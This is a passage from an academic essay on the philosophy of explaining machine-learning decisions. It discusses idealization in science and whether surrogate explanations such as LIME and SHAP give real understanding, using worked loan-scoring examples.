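For Craver and Kaplan, all 10,000 factors would probably be relevant, so a complete explanation would have to include them all. Shorter explanations may still be acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation will often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. But a list of the top ten factors would badly mislead an applicant who took it to be complete, because reversing all ten would still leave the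 score at −180.

Railton's ideal text would also include every factor. Telling an applicant that 5,100 factors counted against them and 4,900 in their favour conveys quite a lot of information about that text, while naming one negative factor conveys very little. With van Fraassen's approach, the applicant can ask a narrower question, such as why a neighbour got the loan and they didn't. If their records differ in only 120 factors, the answer lies among those 120, which is still a long list.

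The objection is weaker than it looks if many of the small influences have a common cause. A single late payment might make 150 factors count against the applicant. Without it, the score would have been 100 and the bank would have approved the loan, so the late payment explains the refusal even though none of the 150 factors does alone. The label on the apple probably works similarly, as one change to the picture that affects many activations in CLIP.

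Researchers don't know how often large models' decisions depend on many small influences that have no common cause or useful summary. OpenAI's small networks used a handful of components to close strings, but OpenAI had trained them to have few connections. Ordinary models often keep most of their behaviour after losing whole layers, which suggests that their computation is spread more widely.

If there is no common cause or useful summary, the bank can still truthfully tell the applicant that thousands of factors counted slightly against the loan and none was decisive. This explains why fixing any one problem wouldn't have helped, but there is no short list of reasons for the refusal that the bank could give.

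## Whether a false statement can be part of an explanation

Scientists often explain things with statements they know to be false. A physicist may treat an ice rink as frictionless to explain how a skater moves, and an economist may assume that every buyer and seller knows everything. The good short accounts of the loan refusal so far only leave things out, but according to premise 3, a graspable account also gets some of the model's behaviour wrong. This may not be a serious fault if explanations can contain false statements.

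### Leaving out, coming close and pretending

An abstraction leaves out detail but says nothing false, like the rule that Strevens's procedure gave for the loan refusal. An approximation is close to the truth by some stated measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of someone saying that a pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds. An idealization deliberately describes something as it is not, as when the same person calculates the period by assuming that the bob is a single point and the string has no mass.

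According to Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, an approximation describes the thing itself inexactly, whereas an idealization brings in a second system, real or imaginary, as a stand-in. Suppose a stone falls from rest through air that resists it slightly. Its speed after $t$ seconds is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) \approx gt$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the resistance. Early in the fall, "the speed is about $gt$" is an approximation. "The stone falls as if in a vacuum" is an idealization, because $gt$ is the exact speed of an imaginary stone in a vacuum.

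A stand-in can be wrong even when a good approximation is available. Norton imagines stretching a ball of radius 1 in one direction, so that it looks more and more like an endless cylinder. As the ball gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36, but the ratio for an endless cylinder is 2. Using the cylinder in place of a very long stretched ball would therefore give a ratio about 15% too low.

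The loan network can have a stand-in too:

$$\text{score} = 10 - D + 0.5\,I$$

This formula has no second unit and no rule that turns negative numbers into zero.

| Income | Debt | Network's score | Stand-in's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | −5 (refusal) | −5 (refusal) |
| 100 | 35 | 10 (loan) | 25 (loan) |
| 12 | 0 | −14 (refusal) | 16 (loan) |

The statement that the bank uses this formula is false, but the formula gives the same decision as the network for everyone with an income of at least 20, even where it gets the score wrong.

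### Why scientists idealize

The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguishes three practices in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). In Galilean idealization, scientists introduce a distortion because they can't yet do the calculation without it, and they expect to remove it later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to what they want to explain, and they don't plan to put the rest back. In multiple-models idealization, they use several scientific models that contradict one another, as weather forecasters do, because no single one is best for every purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that each practice has its own justification, so a reason that justifies one may not justify another.

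Niels Bohr's 1913 description of the hydrogen atom is a Galilean case. Jebeile and Kennedy recount in *Explaining with Models* (2015) that it assumed that the electron moves in a circle, that the nucleus stays still and that the effects of relativity don't matter. Physicists later corrected all three assumptions, and the corrected versions explained more. The philosopher Ernan McMullin took this kind of success as a sign that the original had captured something of the atom's real structure.

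Scientists can't always improve a model by correcting its assumptions one at a time. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that scientific models are much less flexible than the idea of piecemeal correction suggests, and that removing an idealization is itself creative work. So a promise to remove a distortion later may be hard to keep.

### Carbon dioxide in a large and a small container

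The ideal gas law is the example that philosophers discuss most. It describes an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another. Real molecules do all of these things. The van der Waals equation corrects for both their size and their attraction. For one mole of gas (about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules), the two equations are:

$$P_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{RT}{V} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{vdW}} = \frac{RT}{V-b} - \frac{a}{V^2}$$

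Here $P$ is the pressure in atmospheres, $V$ the volume in litres, $T$ the temperature in kelvins, and $R$ a constant equal to 0.08206. For carbon dioxide, $b$ is about 0.0427, which allows for the size of the molecules, and $a$ is about 3.59, which allows for their attraction. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, the results are:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Difference |
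|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

Both rows contain the same false assumptions about the same gas. In the large container the molecules are so far apart that their size and attraction hardly affect the pressure, but in the small one they are close enough to matter a great deal. (The van der Waals equation is itself inexact, though it is much closer to the truth here.)

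The ideal gas law can therefore explain why halving the volume of the large container doubles the pressure. The van der Waals equation gives a factor of 1.99. If someone compresses the gas from one litre to half a litre, the factor is only 1.78, so an explanation that leads us to expect a factor of 2 is missing something.

For some questions, the ideal gas law is also not even approximately right. Carbon dioxide at 300 K turns into a liquid when compressed enough, because its molecules attract one another, and the ideal gas law assumes that they don't.

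### Nitrogen from roads and farms

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, built in 2021 by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. To simplify the calculation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

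If a nature reserve is 8 kilometres from both a motorway and a farm, the calculation would count the farm's nitrogen but none of the motorway's. Suppose the motorway contributes 3% of the nitrogen in the reserve. The total is only 3% too low, which might be fine for someone who wants to know roughly how polluted the reserve is. But someone who wants to divide responsibility between roads and farms would conclude that the motorway contributes nothing.

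Sullivan points out that the Dutch nitrogen model can't have been flawed just because it was false, since the ideal gas law is false too. Simplifying to reduce calculation wasn't unusual either, because physicists also do it. The difference seems to be that the ideal gas law, in a large container, distorts things that barely affect the pressure, whereas the nitrogen assumption distorted the comparison people were making.

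### Does understanding have to be true?

Knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. For example, nobody can know that a bank approved a loan if the bank refused it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is also factive. If it is, and if the purpose of an explanation is understanding, then false statements in an explanation seem only to hinder understanding.

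Catherine Elgin, the best-known opponent of factivity, calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and points out that some of our best science contains them. Physicists use the ideal gas to understand real gases and have no intention of giving it up, so a strict requirement of truth would imply that much of successful science provides no understanding. Elgin also uses the example of Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the planets' motions were made up of circles. Someone who accepts his theory surely still understands the solar system better than someone who thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth. Elgin concludes that an account only has to be "true enough", and that how much is enough depends on the context.

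Jonathan Kvanvig, who thinks that understanding has to be mostly true, replies that idealized accounts give people understanding only "in an honorific sense". That seems too harsh on physicists. A better defense of his view is that Copernicus's followers understood more because more of what they believed was true, including the central claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Likewise, a physicist who uses the ideal gas law believes, correctly, that carbon dioxide in a large container behaves almost exactly as if its molecules had no size, not that they actually have none.

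This reply works for the gas, but it makes understanding depend on what the user knows about the idealization. A student who believes that molecules have no size can do the physicist's calculation for the large container, but will be badly wrong about the small one because the student, unlike the physicist, has a false belief about where the formula applies.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik defends the use of false assumptions in explanations. She argues that the world is too complicated for people to follow all the causes of an event at once, and that a false assumption can make a single causal pattern stand out. For instance, biologists often treat a population as infinitely large. In a real population, chance alone can change how common a gene variant is from one generation to the next. In an infinite population, these chance effects disappear, which makes the effect of natural selection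 easy to see.

The harm this assumption does depends on the size of the real population. In the standard model, if half of the gene copies carry a variant, chance typically shifts that share by about 0.04 percentage points per generation in a population of a million. In a population of ten, the typical shift is about 11 percentage points, which could easily outweigh the effect of selection. A biologist who ignored chance would then give a clear but wrong explanation of why the variant spread.

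Potochnik thinks that scientists leave many of their idealizations unchecked. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that checks look rare because philosophers set too high a standard, expecting each check to end in a much more realistic theory. They find at least three kinds of check in physics, which work within a scientific model, between scientific models, or through measurement. For example, comparing the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation is a check between models, and putting a pressure gauge on a container of gas would be a check through measurement.

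### False assumptions as signs that something is irrelevant

Strevens argues that people misread idealizations when they take them literally. On his view, a physicist who assumes that molecules never collide means that collisions make no difference to the pressure, not that their absence helps to explain it. Strevens's procedure for removing whatever the outcome doesn't need would delete the collisions from the explanation. The false assumption has the same effect, but also draws attention to the deletion.

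On this view, the explanation of the loan refusal can use the stand-in formula without containing a real falsehood. Leaving out the second unit implies that it made no difference to the refusal of the applicant with an income of 40, which is true because $a_2$ was zero. The same omission would imply something false about the applicant with an income of 12. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that some common methods in explainable AI produce minimalist idealizations of this kind.

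Jebeile and Kennedy accept that some idealizations work as Strevens describes, but argue that others help show what is relevant. Their example is a 2015 comparison of computer simulations of galaxies and the gas between them. Radiation knocks electrons off the atoms in this gas, and in the simpler simulations, atoms always recapture electrons at the same rate as they lose them. The more realistic simulations, which let the two rates differ, produced a much larger rise in temperature during the periods when radiation was stripping the gas of its electrons. Comparing the two kinds of simulation showed the researchers that the difference between the rates matters.

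Strevens can reasonably answer that the simpler simulations helped the researchers discover the explanation but are not part of it. The explanation is that the gas heated up as it did because it was out of balance, and this contains no idealization. Still, the case shows that a false account can be useful because it fails, as long as there is a more accurate one to compare it with.

A correct result doesn't show that the factors a simplified account leaves out are irrelevant, because their effects may cancel out. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre at about 1,025 K, it gives a pressure of 168.2 atmospheres, which is less than 1% below the 169.6 given by the van der Waals equation, which includes both factors. Yet allowing for size alone raises the pressure by almost 16 atmospheres, and allowing for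 attraction then lowers it by about 14.

A simple account can reproduce a model's outputs while ignoring two things that strongly affect the decision in opposite directions. Its predictions would be correct until a case came up where only one of the two things was present. To show that something is irrelevant, a researcher therefore has to change it on its own and see whether the output stays the same.

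### Whether the true part does the work

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argued in 2019 that whatever people understand with the help of an idealization comes from what is true in the account, so the falsehood itself contributes nothing. Their main example is again a gas. Physicists can write the pressure as a series with as many terms as they like:

$$\frac{PV}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \dots$$

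This is called the virial equation. The 1 on its own is the ideal gas law, and each further term accounts for interactions in larger groups of molecules. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the van der Waals equation gives a series that starts with 1 − 0.004 + 0.000003 in the large container and 1 − 0.206 + 0.007 in the small one. The first series shows that interactions hardly matter in the large container, and no step in the reasoning requires the false claim that molecules don't interact.

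Sullivan's 2024 paper gives false statements a larger role in explanation. It points out that the ideal gas law makes it obvious that interactions between molecules are irrelevant, while this is harder to see among the details of a more accurate description. For that reason, idealizations can have a permanent place in science even if scientists could remove them. This is compatible with the earlier argument if the benefit is that the idealized version is easier to grasp. That benefit isn't trivial, since people need explanations they can grasp.

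Collin Rice objects in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that scientific models usually can't be divided into a true part and a false part. The assumptions interact, so the whole scientific model misrepresents its subject, and nobody can pick out an accurate part that does the explaining. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice suggests another justification based on universality, physicists' term for the way very different systems sometimes behave alike on a large scale. A distorted scientific model can then be informative because it belongs to the same group as the real system, even if their details differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt whether this explains anything unless the systems also have some features in common.

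Boiling is the standard example of something that seems impossible to explain without a falsehood. In the usual mathematical treatment, only an infinitely large system can have a perfectly sharp change from liquid to gas, yet a kettle contains a finite number of molecules. Some philosophers conclude that physicists need the fiction of an infinite kettle to explain boiling. Norton disagrees, because physicists can calculate how a property changes as the number of molecules grows and then use the value it approaches, just as we can use 2.36 for a very long stretched ball without imagining an endless one. The result is a slightly inexact description of a real kettle, so it is an approximation and not an idealization.

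The stand-in for the loan network is easy to divide into true and false parts. The true part is the debt rule for applicants with an income of at least 20, and the bank could give the applicant that rule without the formula. A surrogate with fifty weights is much more like the cases that worry Rice. Training sets all fifty together, and as Lipton's example of flu and vaccination showed, the sign of one weight can depend on which other factors are present. Nobody could mark each weight as true or false. They could only test particular predictions from the surrogate against the model.

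### Toy models of an AI model

The philosopher Andrés Páez thinks the usual theories of idealization don't fit surrogate models. His paper *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses surrogates that are simple enough for people without technical training, such as short decision trees. In one example, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Researchers extracted a single tree from the forest that imitated its classifications. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people who used it could answer more questions about which groups were at risk than people who used a list of rules.

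Páez argues that such a tree isn't a Galilean idealization, because nobody plans to remove its distortions. Removing them all would turn the tree back into the model that people couldn't understand. This is a good point, since the distortions exist because of the limits of human readers, which faster computers won't change.

Páez also denies that the tree is a minimalist idealization. A minimalist account has to identify the real difference-makers, but the methods for building simple surrogates can produce many different surrogates that are equally accurate. Páez concludes that there is no fact of the matter for them to get right.

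Suppose a bank's model bases its decisions on applicants' debt and income. One surrogate uses the same inputs, another uses postcodes, and both agree with the model equally often. Their accuracy doesn't tell us which to prefer, but the postcode surrogate is wrong about what made the difference to the model's decisions. Anyone who can run the model can investigate which inputs did.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and recommends that researchers stop talking about explanation. The paper responds to the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who hold that a network's output has an ordinary scientific explanation however complex the network is. On their view, the output follows from the input and a full list of the weights. Páez replies that a list of weights isn't a law of nature, and that nobody can know whether such a list is true, because the layers inside a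 network are hidden and many different sets of weights would produce the same predictions.

The second reply is wrong about networks in general. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3 and read them. Other weights would have given similar results, but that doesn't matter because the file contains the ones the model uses. A bank can inspect its own model, but its customers usually can't because they lack access to it.

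Páez's positive proposal, that understanding is success in use, is more persuasive. On this view, people understand a system to the extent that they can say what would happen if things were different, get the results they want, or find and fix a fault. What counts as success depends on the user. A patient and a programmer need different things from the diabetes model, and a simple tree could be enough for one of them. Researchers can also test this kind of understanding easily by giving people tasks and seeing how they do.

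Such tests don't always favour the simplest explanations. In one experiment that Páez describes, participants received rules, examples of what would have changed a system's advice, or no explanation. Only the rules helped people identify the deciding factor, and neither the rules nor the examples helped them predict the system's advice in new situations. Páez therefore requires that a surrogate match the model's performance reasonably well and that studies show its intended users can understand it. Researchers often skip such studies. In a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated "what would have changed the result" explanations included a study with users.

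Páez says that this kind of understanding isn't factive, partly because people can't verify most statements about what would have happened if things had been different. That worry is reasonable for history or the climate, but much less of a problem for a trained model, since the bank can enter a debt of 30 and see that the model approves the loan. And if understanding is the ability to get such answers right, truth matters a great deal. The surrogate can be a false description of how the model works, as long as users draw true conclusions from it about their own questions. Páez says that the surrogate has to be "causal enough" for the purpose, and a factivist could accept nearly all of this account.

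### From the model to the world

An account may idealize the model, and the model may idealize the part of the world it makes predictions about. Someone who forgets the second idealization can learn something true about the model and still draw a false conclusion about the world.

Páez suggests, for example, that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide what to change in their lives, since it shows that lower cholesterol together with less tobacco affects whether the model classes a person as high-risk. But the forest based its classifications on prescriptions, demographic data and diagnosis codes. If a patient stops smoking, the classification will change only if the records do, and changing the records doesn't by itself change the patient's chance of developing diabetes. Páez concedes that the tree doesn't supply the missing causal knowledge and calls it a first step towards finding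 that knowledge.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* distinguishes a strong conclusion, about how something in the world actually works, from a weak one, about how it might work. Even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation can't establish the strong conclusion, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness depends on how the world produces the outcomes.

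The weak conclusion can hold despite a good deal of idealization. It provides objectual understanding, a grasp of how the things in some area are connected, and a person can have some of this without being able to explain any particular event. But even a claim about how diabetes might work needs support from outside the model. It has to fit with established theory, agree with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or be testable by experiment. Otherwise, the feature the model relies on could be an accident of the data.

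This argument limits what a doctor can conclude about diabetes, but it doesn't undermine an account of why the model classed someone as high-risk, which only has to be right about the model. The loan applicant's position is simpler than the patient's because the outcome the applicant wants to change is the bank's decision itself.

### What the defenders of falsehood still require

The philosophers who defend idealization do not accept just any convenient falsehood. Whether an account is "true enough" for Elgin or "causal enough" for Páez depends on its purpose, so an account that distorts what its user is asking about fails by their standards too. The Dutch nitrogen model, for example, would fail for anyone who wanted to compare roads with farms.

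Sullivan proposes ways to test whether a simplified account explains a model's decision. One test is whether the account gives the same output as the model for every input. Rao's theorem implies that no account significantly simpler than the model can pass. A more useful test covers a single decision. Researchers remove from the input the features that the account treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still makes the same decision. A simple account can pass this test for one loan applicant even if it fails for another. Sullivan also considers accepting accounts that pass only with a certain probability. That may be good enough for a developer looking for errors, but a person who was refused a loan may want the actual reason, not the most probable one.

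Users also have to know where an idealization stops working. The London Underground map distorts the routes of the tunnels. Passengers can still use it to find out where to change trains, but it would mislead someone who used it to judge the distance between two stations. Sullivan notes that the ideal gas law succeeds largely because its users know enough physics to see where it is false. Most people who receive an explanation of an AI model's decision have no such knowledge, so the explanation has to include a description of its limits.

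The bank could therefore use the stand-in formula to explain its decision to the applicant with an income of 40, if it added that the formula holds only for incomes of at least 20 and only for the decision, not the score. It couldn't use the formula to answer a regulator who asks about the poorest applicants. And if the bank also used the score to set interest rates, the formula would mislead even applicants with high incomes. According to the formula, if someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 35 earned another 10, their score would rise by 5, but the network would leave it at 10.

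## Simple surrogate models and the charge of rationalization

A bank can write a stand-in formula, or surrogate, by hand for a three-line network, but it needs a program to do this for a large model. The two best-known programs are LIME and SHAP. Both can build a surrogate from the model's outputs alone, so they work with almost any model. Critics compare the results to rationalizations, the respectable reasons a person thinks up after making a decision.

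### How LIME fits a line to one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a single decision, the program takes five steps:

1. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a picture.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input (5,000 in one of the paper's examples) by removing pieces at random.
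3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It decides how much each copy should count, with copies closer to the original counting more.
5. It picks a few of the pieces, up to a limit that the user sets, and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the recorded outputs.

The best fit is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

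Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the surrogate's output, and $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The number $\sigma$ determines how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, and so what counts as "local".

Suppose another bank uses a model that multiplies. With income $I$ and debt $D$ in tens of thousands of dollars, the score is $I \times (10 - D)$, and the bank grants a loan if the score is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 5 scores 25, so the bank refuses. Nobody can delete the income from a loan application as they might delete a word from a message, so this example changes the numbers slightly instead. Four copies are enough:

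| Income | Debt | Model's score | Line's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 36 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 15 |

All four copies are equally far from the applicant, so they count equally. The two with an income of 6 have an average score of 30, and the two with an income of 4 have an average of 20. The fitted line therefore adds 5 points for each unit of income. By the same reasoning, it subtracts 5 for each unit of debt:

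$$\text{score} \approx 25 + 5\,(I-5) - 5\,(D-5)$$

This line correctly predicts that one more unit of income would raise the applicant's score to 6 × 5 = 30, enough to get the loan. But for someone with an income of 8 and a debt of 7, the line also predicts 30, while the model gives 8 × 3 = 24. The bank would refuse this person, who scores lower than the original applicant.

Multiplying out the model's formula shows where the error comes from. If income rises by $i$ and debt by $d$, the true score is

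$$(5+i)(5-d) = 25 + 5i - 5d - id$$

The line leaves out only the last term, so it is exact for anyone who differs from the applicant in just one of the two numbers, even someone with an income of 9. It is slightly wrong for a close neighbour whose income and debt are both one unit higher. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the applicant, but here the error depends on whether both numbers change.

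Linear surrogates have trouble with factors that matter in combination. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss this weakness using the example of telling a bee from a spider. A person might change their mind about a supposed bee only on learning that it has both eight legs and no wings, so there is no good answer to how much the legs matter by themselves. Linear surrogates also have trouble with curvature, where a factor's effect depends on how far it changes.

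Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful line if the model bends sharply even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing users the result. In the loan example, the line is off by one point on each copy, which is a fair indication of its error for near neighbours but not for the person with an income of 8. The method can also fail because of the choice of pieces. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole picture.

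### SHAP and the choice of a reference group

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among the factors that went into it. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average output for a reference group and fills in the values from the case being explained one at a time. The effect of each value can depend on the order, so SHAP averages that effect over all possible orders.

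Suppose the reference group has an average income of 6 and an average debt of 3, and the two vary independently. The group's average score is then 6 × 7, or 42. Filling in the applicant's income first lowers the score by 7, to 35, and adding the debt lowers it by another 10. Filling in the debt first lowers the score by 12, and adding the income lowers it by another 5. Averaged over the two orders, the effect is −6 for income and −11 for debt, so debt seems to matter almost twice as much.

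With a richer reference group, whose average income is 10 and average debt is 4, the same calculation gives −27.5 for income and −7.5 for debt. Income now seems to matter more than three times as much as debt, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The line from LIME gives both factors the same importance, 5 points per unit.

These results don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. The line measures the effect of small changes to this applicant's numbers, while SHAP measures the effect of the applicant's differences from a particular group. But someone who hears only that "debt was the main factor" can't tell which one the bank measured. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise the same problem about salaries. A program can measure a salary's contribution only by comparing it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to choose.

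Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the output among the factors satisfies three reasonable conditions. One condition, local accuracy, requires the shares to add up to the model's output for the given input, as they do here (42 − 6 − 11 = 25). LIME's usual settings violate at least one of the conditions. But the proof takes the treatment of missing factors as given, so it doesn't settle which reference group is right. Local accuracy also guarantees only that the shares add up to one applicant's score, which the bank already knew.

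### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known attack on surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the model.

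Like Hinton's point about pedestrians, this objection works only against an explanation that could replace the model. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation in roughly this way, as any interpretable approximation of the original model. But the bank could give the applicant the line and say that it holds when only one of the two numbers changes, and everything in that account would be true. The bank can also check any particular claim by running the model.

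Rudin's other objection is harder to answer. A surrogate that matches a model's outputs may still rely on completely different factors, as the one based on postcodes did. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, Rudin points out, so a surrogate that uses race can predict the scores well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. If a defendant were told "the model predicts you will be arrested because you are black", that explanation could be false even if the surrogate predicted the scores accurately.

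Rudin also shows two heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph an image model relied on. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost identical, so neither can explain why the model chose one label over the other. Rudin would rather call such outputs "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Boris Babic and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that the reasons an algorithm constructs after a model makes a prediction are not necessarily the actual reasons for that prediction. In their view, people who receive these explanations get only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works.

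### Fleisher's defence

Will Fleisher, who calls this the rationalization objection, replied to it in 2022. He reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the model.
2. A surrogate sometimes gives different outputs from the model.
3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

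Surrogates therefore probably don't give people much understanding. This conclusion is milder than Babic's because it allows that people may gain a little, which makes it easier to defend.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates work differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it. He denies that this prevents understanding, since the same is true of the ideal gas law and many other idealized scientific models. He argues that LIME's distortions share three benefits with good idealizations. They simplify, producing a short weighted sum that a person can work out with pen and paper. They show what is irrelevant, as when LIME greys out the parts of a picture that made no important difference. They also focus attention on one pattern by leaving out others that are real but would obscure it, as biologists do when they treat a population as infinite.

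One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples is good evidence for Fleisher's view. They trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new examples right. LIME showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Although the surrogate only crudely approximated the model, it led the researchers to discover why the model's accuracy on these messages was misleading.

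The comparison with idealization is weakest when it comes to flagging which factors don't matter. A physicist who sets the effect of molecular collisions to zero has evidence that they hardly matter. LIME may leave out a factor just because the user has limited how many it can include. If the bank allows only one factor, LIME has to drop either income or debt, although both matter equally in the applicant's case, and a reader who took the missing factor to be irrelevant would be misled.

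Fleisher's reply is also incomplete. The objection is that surrogates *probably* fail to give understanding, so showing that they sometimes succeed doesn't refute it. He needs some reason to think that success isn't rare, but he concedes that it may be rare at present, and that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which factors mattered most. His main claim, that nothing rules out success in principle, seems right, but it doesn't help an applicant decide whether to believe the bank's letter.

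### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan accepts that a false surrogate can explain a decision, but argues that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at idealization. Whether it achieves it is a separate question, which researchers have to test. Sullivan's procedure has four stages:

1. **Purpose.** Researchers state what the explanation is for, such as understanding a refusal or getting a loan next time.
2. **Practice.** They choose a kind of idealization that suits the purpose and justify the choice.
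3. **Ideals and rules.** They turn the aims of that practice into tests that a surrogate can pass or fail.
4. **Presentation.** They check with users that the explanation doesn't mislead them.

A surrogate can fail at any stage, or because two stages don't fit together. Tests of its outputs and omissions belong to the third stage, where Sullivan assumes the aim is minimalist idealization.

The "map" test requires a match on every input. The line in the loan example fails it, for example at an income of 8 and a debt of 7. Across the 100 combinations of whole-number incomes from 1 to 10 and debts from 0 to 9, the model approves 43 loans and the line predicts approval for 55. The two disagree in 12 cases, and in all 12 the line predicts approval for a loan that the bank would refuse.

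The "prob" version of the test relaxes this requirement to agreement with a stated probability. The line agrees with the model in 88% of cases, so it passes if the threshold is 80% and fails if it is 90%. Sullivan suspects that even 80% is too low to show that a surrogate has found the real causes. The percentage also doesn't show that the errors all go the same way, which would matter to anyone who used the line to decide whether to apply.

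The "elimination" test removes supposedly irrelevant factors from a single case. The full line passes trivially because it includes both income and debt, which leaves nothing to remove. Suppose instead that LIME's explanation is limited to one factor, income. Removing the debt means replacing it with some other value. With a debt of 6, the score is 20 and the bank still refuses, but with a debt of 3, the score is 35 and the bank approves. The shorter explanation therefore fails, but a researcher who tried only a debt of 6 would think it had passed. As with SHAP, the result depends on what replaces the missing factor.

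None of this would necessarily catch an error like the one Rudin suspects in the COMPAS case. The elimination test examines the factors a surrogate leaves out, so a surrogate that wrongly includes race could pass it. That surrogate could also agree with COMPAS often enough to pass the prob test. The strict map test would expose the error by comparing defendants who differ only in race, but hardly any simple surrogate can pass that test. Researchers therefore also need to change each factor the surrogate names and see whether the model's output changes.

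Sullivan concluded in 2024 that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealizations. Neither passes the map test. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that carried out the elimination test. People who control a model can also make such explanations hide what the model relies on.

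Explanations of the form "with one more unit of income, you would have got the loan" come from running the model itself, but Sullivan argues that they are still open to these criticisms, because someone has to select one change from many and the right selection depends on the purpose. If the main reason for a refusal was the applicant's gender, an explanation meant to help them reapply would leave it out, since they can't act on it, and they might never learn why the bank refused.

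Advice has to be right about the world as well as the model. Suppose the applicant can earn one more unit only by taking a distant job, and has to borrow one unit to buy a car. The bank's statement about income is still true, but following it lowers the score to 6 × 4, or 24. A 2020 survey that Sullivan cites found that most work on giving such advice doesn't try to model such connections.

Sullivan considers one remedy, multiple-models idealization, which uses LIME, SHAP and other methods together. Someone would have to decide how to weigh the results when they conflict, as the two SHAP calculations and the line do here. Sullivan thinks this could work for engineers who audit a model but would probably confuse most other people.

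### What a local explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much a person can infer from an explanation. The person starts with all the models they think the bank might be using and rules out those that would have given a different decision. The explanation is informative if it rules out more models, so that those left can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of people.

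By this measure, the slopes of the loan line are useless to someone who knows only that the bank's score varies smoothly. For any finite sample of other applicants, and any scores they might have, some smooth function gives them those scores and has exactly the same slopes at this point. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP when the model may be a decision tree of any depth.

The slopes become informative if the person also knows a limit on how fast they can change. In the loan example, the slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance between two applicants, so the line is never off by more than half the square of that distance. For an applicant with an income of 6.2 and a debt of 5, the line gives 31 and can be off by at most 0.72, so the applicant can be sure of a loan. For an income of 8 and a debt of 7, the line can be off by as much as 6.5, so the true score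 could be anywhere from 23.5 to 36.5. The bank could include this limit in its explanation to show people where to stop relying on it.

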